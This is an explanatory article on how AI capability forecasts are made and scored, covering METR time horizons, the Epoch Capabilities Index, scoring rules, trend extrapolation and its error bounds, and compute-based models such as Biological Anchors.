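# Choosing and Weighting Forecasting Methods for AI Capability Trends

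## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are scored

AI capability forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first be able to do a given thing. Governments use these estimates to plan regulation and security measures, investors use them to decide what to fund, and AI companies use them to set research agendas. Much of the data comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results and tracks trends in AI development.

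There are four main ways to forecast AI capabilities. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements of a capability and extends it. An input-based model predicts capability from inputs such as computing power, algorithms and research labour. Pooled judgement combines the probabilities or dates that several people give. A combined forecast weights the outputs of several methods by some rule. All four need a target specific enough that the forecast can turn out wrong, and a way to score the forecast once the outcome is known.

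### Three kinds of target

The narrowest target is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a marking procedure. A question such as whether any system will pass 80% on a named mathematics test by the end of next year has a clear answer, but it doesn't stay useful for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best systems all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them. The test also can't distinguish systems early on, when they all score near zero.

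To track progress for longer, researchers combine many tasks or tests into one measure with no maximum score. Two prominent examples are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. The ECI is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Both measures come from a statistical fit, so anyone who extrapolates them is extrapolating estimates.

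Other forecasts concern milestones, such as the first system that can automate AI research. These forecasts matter most to decisions, but they are also where forecasters most easily misunderstand one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence. It also separates the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from its measurable effect on the economy. The choice of milestone can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

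Automated AI research is no better defined. One definition in the RAND review requires a system to automate all or nearly all of the research and development process. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is a model that can make further progress on deep learning and on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A system could meet OpenAI's description while people still did much of the research.

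### How a time horizon is estimated

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure. The researchers first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful human attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

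Success falls as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1. One way to write it is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task. For each AI system, the fit picks the values of h and β that best match the record of passes and failures. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success drops with length.

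A system with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 should pass a 30-minute task 80% of the time and an eight-hour task 20% of the time, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula for the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the 50% and 80% horizons are further apart when the curve is shallower. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

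METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon thus doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every two-hour task. Nor does it mean that the system can work unattended for two hours. Task length is based on the time a capable newcomer to the project would need. On some of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

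The estimates are less reliable at the top of the range. METR's enlarged suite of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed all of a later model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon of that model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. With no unexpected failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply.

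In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. Its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out that November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

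If a suite contains easy tasks, every system's measured horizon will be too high, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any one system's level. But forecasting when AI will reach a milestone requires a level. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. It is a separate assumption that a system that reaches 167 hours on well-specified, automatically marked tasks could do a month of real work. Naam disputes this assumption in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks.

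### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

METR runs its own test suite, but Epoch AI relies mostly on existing scores, and most models have been tested on only some benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method behind the index, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A plain average would unfairly lower the score of any model that happened to be tested on harder benchmarks.

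The index avoids this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is again logistic:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. If the same group of models scores 70% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and the fit can then place a model tested on only one of them on that scale.

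Epoch AI's own figures make an example. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose one model scores 39% on WeirdML, another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, and neither has taken the other's test. Solving the formula for C puts the first at about 140 and the second at about 150. (In practice Epoch AI wants at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model, and it publishes a range around most values.)

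Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says in its *FAQ* that absolute values are meaningless, but differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Because each model gets a single score, the index doesn't show how a model's ability varies across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their scores on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

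### Log and logit scales

If the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in one year and from 10% to 20% in a later year, the second gain is five times the first in percentage points. But the score doubled both times, so the two gains are the same size on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

A log scale suits a quantity with no upper limit, such as a time horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace makes a straight line on this scale, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A percentage score can't keep doubling, because three doublings from 20% would give 160%. The logit scale accounts for this limit by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

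| Change in score | Percentage points | Ratio (log scale) | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 1.02 | 0.71 |

For scores near 0%, the logit and log scales are nearly the same. Near 100%, halving the failure rate moves the logit about as much as doubling the success rate does near 0%. If a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in a year and its logit keeps rising by the same amount each year, the next four scores will be 36%, 56%, 74% and 87%, which form an S-curve on ordinary axes. The ECI formula implies the same shape because it sets the logit of the expected score to α(C − D), which rises in a straight line when capability grows steadily.

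Analysts need to treat low scores with care. On a test of 50 problems, an increase from 2% to 4% is one extra correct answer. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options yields 25% on average, and analysts have to subtract that floor before taking logits.

Equal steps on a log scale may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a factor of ten.

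### Scoring rules

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a model will pass a threshold by December scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

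Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30. Without squaring, the forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would give the better score. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect to gain by misstating a belief.

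The log score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event occurs and 1.20 if it does not. The two rules treat near-certain forecasts differently. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score barely changes, while the log score rises to 6.9 and has no upper limit. The log score is therefore the stricter choice where a confident miss would be harmful.

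Many AI forecasts are ranges. The interval score, where lower is better, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/a times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range, where a is the probability the forecast leaves outside the range. For an 80% interval, a is 0.2, so the multiplier is 10. This multiplier discourages forecasters from making ranges too narrow or too wide. Raising the upper end by one unit adds one point for width and removes ten points of penalty if the outcome is still higher, so it improves the expected score only while the chance of such an outcome exceeds 10%.

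The scale has to be chosen before forecasts are scored. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 1 to 4 hours for a model's time horizon. Measured in doublings, the interval is 2 wide. An outcome of 2 hours falls inside it and scores 2. An outcome of 8 hours misses by one doubling and scores 2 + 10 × 1 = 12, as does an outcome of 30 minutes. In plain hours, the same two misses score 43 and 8, so the forecaster would have good reason to worry far more about forecasting too low than too high.

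### Calibration and backtesting

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of events given a 70% chance should happen, and about 80% of 80% intervals should contain the answer. Nguyen and Fithian check the calibration of time-horizon curves by plotting the fitted chance of success against the share of attempts that AI systems passed.

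A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If three of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave all ten a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gave 60% to five of them, including the three that happened, and 0% to the rest. The second forecaster has a better average Brier score, 0.12 compared with 0.21, because they could tell which events were more likely.

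Judging calibration requires many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. For example, no one can yet score a forecast that AI research will be fully automated in 2035. Forecasts about the same few AI systems also tend to be right or wrong together, so fifty of them may provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

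A backtest avoids part of the wait for outcomes. The analyst picks a past date, gives the method only the data available then, and scores its forecast against what followed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does a simple version by fitting the time-horizon trend to models released before AI coding agents took off and comparing the line with later models. Ho and colleagues backtested the trend in their capability scores, starting from September 2024. Their line was slightly too low, but they had deliberately chosen a start just before progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a result depends heavily on the start date, so it is better to repeat the backtest from several dates.

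Backtests are easy to confuse with cross-validation. In cross-validation, a researcher hides some of the tasks, fits the curve to the others and predicts the hidden results. METR does this, as do Nguyen and Fithian. Cross-validation shows whether a curve describes today's systems well, but not whether a trend will continue.

Keeping later knowledge out of a backtest is harder. Epoch AI refits all its scores together whenever new results arrive, so a 2024 model's ECI today reflects tests from 2025 and 2026. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two GPT-4 versions and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which also made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster. A backtest from 2025 has to start from the numbers as they stood in 2025, and the analyst must then decide whether to score the forecast on the old measure or the new one.

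## The case for extending the measured trend

Trend extrapolation requires little beyond past measurements and some reason to think growth will continue at about the same rate. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate how much computing power companies will buy, how fast researchers will improve algorithms, or how much capability either will yield. Any of those estimates could be wrong, and the measured trend already reflects the combined effect of these factors.

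Defenders of the method also point out that growth has been steady while the techniques changed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about two seconds for GPT-2, 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) and three hours for GPT-5. That is a 5,400-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-5, or a little over 12 doublings in about six and a half years. In that time developers went from models that continued a text to chatbots and then to reasoning models, and a forecaster who extended the line in 2022 didn't need to foresee any of these changes.

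The other main measure also rises in a roughly straight line, although its construction doesn't force it to. Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no information about release dates or computing power, yet the scores of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To link the two measures, they used about 60% of the models that also had a METR time horizon, then checked the link on the rest. Their score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

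METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can check the record. The usual precedent for this kind of forecast is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. It held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Gordon Moore revised the rate from a doubling every year to one every two years, so the precedent supports continued exponential growth better than it supports any particular doubling time.

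### Fitting the line

The standard method is a log-linear fit, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the measurements. Four models that METR re-estimated in January 2026 are enough to illustrate it.

| Model | Days after 24 February 2025 | Measured horizon (minutes) | Log₂ of horizon | Fitted horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 | 5.91 | 74 |
| o3 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 | 99 |
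| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 | 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 | 356 |

The analyst first chooses which models to include. METR and Epoch AI normally use only models that beat every earlier one at release, because a line through all releases would describe the typical model rather than the best. The analyst then takes the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon in minutes. An increase of one is one doubling, so the fourth column counts doublings above one minute.

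The line to fit is

log₂(horizon) = a + b × days

Least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. Multiplying each model's distance from the average date by its distance from the average logarithm, then adding up the products, gives 369.9. Dividing that by the sum of the squared date distances, 44,490, gives a slope b of 0.0083 doublings a day, so one doubling takes about 120 days. The line starts at a = 6.21, or 74 minutes.

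To forecast, the analyst puts a later date into the same equation. At the end of 2026, which is day 675, the line reaches 11.82, or about 3,600 minutes (2^11.82), which is 60 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's measured 320 minutes and applying the same doubling time gives 54 hours instead, because that model was slightly below the line.

Kwa and colleagues had good reason to trust the slope of the trend more than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as known exactly. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in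 either direction.

If every horizon is 2.3 times too high, the slope of the trend on a logarithmic scale does not change, because every base-2 logarithm is too high by the same 1.2. At a doubling time of 131 days, correcting the error would move the projected date of any milestone about five months later.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* replies that the measure is almost no evidence of whether such systems will arrive, partly because METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. A partial answer is that the doubling time is still right if that group was too fast or too slow by the same factor on every task. But if METR's stronger engineers took on the harder tasks, the bias would change with task length and the doubling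 time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

### How the error grows with lead time

A fitted trend may not continue, so a forecaster needs to know how far off such trends have been in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied this with historical data on 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the series continues from its new level instead of returning to the old line.

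Suppose the shocks are independent and each has variance σ². A forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead. The forecast has two sources of error.

- The shocks still to come. There are τ of them, and their variances add up to σ²τ.
- The error in the estimated drift. An average over m years has variance σ²/m. The forecaster applies that average τ times, so the error is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ², which gives σ²τ²/m.

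The shocks to come are independent of the past ones that distorted the drift estimate, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

If m = 2.5, about the length of the record from spring 2024 to autumn 2026, the variance is σ²(1 + 0.4) = 1.4σ² for a forecast one year ahead and σ²(4 + 6.4) = 10.4σ² for one four years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of 2.7, from 1.18σ to 3.22σ. If σ is half a doubling, the one-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the four-year forecast by a factor of 3.

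Most of the variance in a one-year forecast comes from future shocks, but in a four-year forecast most of it comes from uncertainty about the drift. More frequent measurements barely reduce that uncertainty, because the best estimate of the drift in a random walk is the total change divided by the elapsed time. Twenty models tested over two and a half years therefore give hardly a better estimate than the first and last alone. A longer record helps more. With seven years of data instead of two and a half, the variance of the four-year forecast drops from 10.4σ² to 6.3σ².

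The forecaster also has to estimate σ. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a companion study, accounts for this with a correction from Farmer and Lafond. Measured in units of the estimated σ rather than the true σ, the average squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. The factor is 2 with five yearly changes, and the average isn't finite with three or fewer. Someone with two and a half years of AI data therefore needs to take σ from more frequent measurements or from other technologies.

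Farmer and Lafond backtested their approach on the historical data. They allowed for shocks that are correlated from one year to the next. If good years tend to follow good years, long forecasts are less certain than the simple formula implies. After they rescaled the forecast errors, the errors for many different technologies and lead times followed the same distribution. This is the best evidence that trend extrapolation can come with a realistic error range, but it concerns the costs of technologies, and nobody has an AI record long enough for the same test.

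The companion study also compared extrapolation over time with a method that predicts cost from cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' forecasts were off in the same direction and by a similar amount. For these technologies, then, knowing more about what drove the trend would rarely have corrected a bad forecast.

### Which years to fit

A longer record reduces the error only if the drift has stayed the same, and METR's data suggest that it hasn't. In January 2026 METR estimated the doubling time over three periods ending with the same models: 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

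Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, is a convenient starting point. The end of 2026 is 402 days after its release. The first row below uses a doubling time of 207 days, close to the seven months that METR originally reported for 2019 to 2025.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2026 | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original long-run trend | 207 days | 1.9 | about 20 hours |
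| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.1 | about 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.5 | about 122 hours |

The highest projection is six times the lowest after little more than a year. (METR's newer full-series figure of 196.5 days would give 22 hours.) At the same three rates, the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in September 2028, September 2027 or February 2027.

The estimate within each window is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which turns the 45-hour projection into a range of 30 to 72 hours. With a 131-day doubling time, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, gives a projection of 24 to 102 hours. METR's table has no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

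Trends fitted to short windows respond quickly to real changes, but also to noise. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt interpreted this as progress only somewhat faster than before. By early 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was well above the old trend line, but its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move that estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the latest speed-up was real.

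The steepest line, with its 89-day doubling time, probably also overstates how fast horizons grow once models are past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. METR estimates a horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, so a window that begins in 2024 includes a period when horizons could grow several-fold with little gain in ability. Models already past 30 minutes can't repeat that growth. Fitting only longer horizons would avoid the problem but leave even fewer data points. The four 2025 models in the worked example are all past 30 minutes, and their doubling time was 120 days.

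METR's January suite couldn't show which of the three projections was right, because all three exceed 16 hours, the point at which its measurements became unreliable. In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used a new suite that includes much longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, that rate gives 68 hours at the end of 2026, between the projections from the 2023 and 2024 windows. The long-run doubling time of seven months looks too long to describe recent progress.

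However, a growth rate measured on a new task suite can't confirm a horizon level measured on an old one, because changing the tasks can shift every horizon. The new results also limit the kinds of work to which the trend applies. Newsroom America reports that exponential growth continued on tasks with automatically checkable answers, but that models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on real work inside a laboratory has grown too, but from a lower base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

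### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a machine-learning test. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

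The curves were judged by backtests from a series of dates, each later than the last by one observation. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was forecast error over the six months after each date.

The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the three. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when the researchers chose the models in other ways, such as including only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

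This weakens the claim that growth is steady through changes of technique. Exponential growth continued under the new technique, but at a different rate, and a forecast that extended the old line would have been too low. No one could have fitted the best pair of lines in advance, because the second line depends on reasoning models, which didn't exist yet. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the new growth rate. These curves give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for the next five years.

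A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on these conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train directly on the result.

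There may have been another break in the trend since. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR investigated Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. The evidence for a break comes partly from models that Anthropic hasn't released, and thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Outsiders who extrapolate from public models might therefore not notice a change in the growth rate until months after it began.

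### Does every exponential bend?

The most common objection to extending the trend is that no exponential lasts. Growth runs into some limit, and the curve turns out to have been the early part of an S-curve. For AI, the limit might come from slower growth in computing power or a shortage of data.

The bend in an S-curve is hard to see in advance. In the standard logistic curve, the growth rate equals the initial rate multiplied by (1 − the fraction of the ceiling already reached), so at a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is much wider than that, so the data couldn't reveal such a slowdown. Yet an exponential that doubles every 131 days would go from a tenth of the ceiling to the ceiling itself in only 14 months. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore no evidence for or against a nearby ceiling, and people who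 predict a bend have to say where it will come.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that forecasters who predict a trend will flatten usually expect it to happen too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, official forecasts showed solar installations flattening, but they kept growing. In early 2026, a team at Wharton, the business school, fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizons, and the next model released exceeded it. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often predicted bends fail to appear. He also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

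He advises modeling the process if one understands it. For a trend whose cause is unknown, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that we should expect something to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life.

Say the trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. If our moment is random, the fraction already over, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + t). The chance that a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is at most T/(T + t) is just T/(T + t). So

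P(the trend lasts at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

Setting P to one half gives t = T, which is Lindy's Law. Alexander counts the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which gives his 22% chance that it ends sooner. He says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long durations.

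Under the same rule, a 90% interval for the remaining life of a seven-year trend runs from about four months to 133 years. The estimate also depends on how the trend is defined. AI progress in general has lasted seven years by Alexander's count, but the faster pace that began in 2024 has lasted about two and a half, so its chance of lasting another two years is 2.5/4.5, or 56%. Extending the 89-day line assumes that the faster pace continues, so the relevant probability is 56% rather than the 78% for the longer trend. A trend can also end by speeding up, as happened in 2024.

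The rule is a reasonable default for someone who knows only a trend's age. It ignores all other evidence, including planned data centres and their cost, how long training data will last, the limits that similar technologies ran into, and any sign in the latest measurements that growth is already changing. It also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. People start to study a trend after it has become impressive, which may be late in its life, so the rule can overestimate how long the trend will continue. Alexander applies the rule only to people who decline to model AI progress, and asks anyone who predicts a bend from a model to show the model.

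## The case for modelling the inputs

A fitted trend gives no guidance on what happens when one of its causes, such as spending on AI, changes. Capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so it can't keep multiplying for long without taking up a large share of the world economy. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend has to assume that slower spending won't matter or that something else will make up for it. With an input-based model, the forecaster can enter slower spending and calculate how much later each milestone would arrive.

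If every input keeps growing at its old pace, extrapolating the capability trend and modelling its inputs give much the same forecast, and the input-based model only adds assumptions. Modelling the inputs helps when an input changes pace, or when the capability has no past measurements to extrapolate. In 2020 nobody had measured time horizons, but forecasters had long records of how much computation AI developers used and what it cost.

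### From spending to a date

The basic calculation multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending here means the cost of training one model. Multiplying it by the computation a dollar buys gives physical compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result since a base year. John Crox estimates in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) that a given level of capability took about a tenth as much computation in 2024 as in 2022. By that estimate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2024 counts as about 10^26 effective FLOP, with 2022 as the base year.

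Because the quantities multiply, their growth factors do too. Crox, who takes most of his figures from Epoch AI, has spending growing 2.5-fold a year, computation per dollar growing by 35% to 60%, and algorithmic efficiency tripling. With 40% for computation per dollar, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5 a year. The time until developers reach a required amount is

years = log₁₀(required / current) / log₁₀(annual growth factor)

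The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, still to go, and the denominator is the number that developers cover each year. Suppose a milestone needs a thousand times today's effective compute. At 10.5-fold growth a year, the wait is 3/1.02, or 2.9 years. If spending stopped growing while the other two inputs kept growing at the same rates, the growth factor would fall to 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and the wait would rise to 4.8 years.

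An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the forecast date by about a year at 10.5-fold annual growth, and by two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth. An error in the growth rate scales the whole wait, so it shifts the date most when the target is far away.

The formula also assumes that better algorithms give the same multiple at every scale, which isn't always true. The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced networks called LSTMs in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore depend on growing compute. If so, 4.8 years is too short, because slower growth in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms.

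### The Biological Anchors report

The hardest number to estimate is the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated it by comparison with living things. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a neural network that does as much. She then lowered that figure for each later year to allow for better algorithms.

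A network that has to plan further ahead takes more computation to train, so Cotra made separate estimates, which she called "anchors", for planning horizons of seconds, weeks and years. Another of her anchors was far higher, at the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution.

Cotra gave more weight to the anchors she found more plausible. The weighted mix is a probability distribution over the compute needed to train transformative AI. The chance that someone can train it by a given year is the share of that distribution below the effective compute available that year. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's best-guess inputs gave about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was therefore in the early 2050s. Cotra's own median, which allowed for other considerations, was 2050, and in 2022 she moved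 it to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that the Bio Anchors estimates barely change if one keeps only the human-brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days, because the lowest and highest anchors roughly cancel out.

### What the post-mortem found

Alexander's article is a post-mortem on the report, written when most forecasts had moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He concludes that Cotra's structure held up. AI improved mainly through more compute, and her growth rates for spending and for computation per dollar were fairly close. She left out the trend towards longer training runs, which added to physical compute. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year but which grew by about 3.0.

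Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers can't optimise directly for a system nobody has built. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, or a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year.

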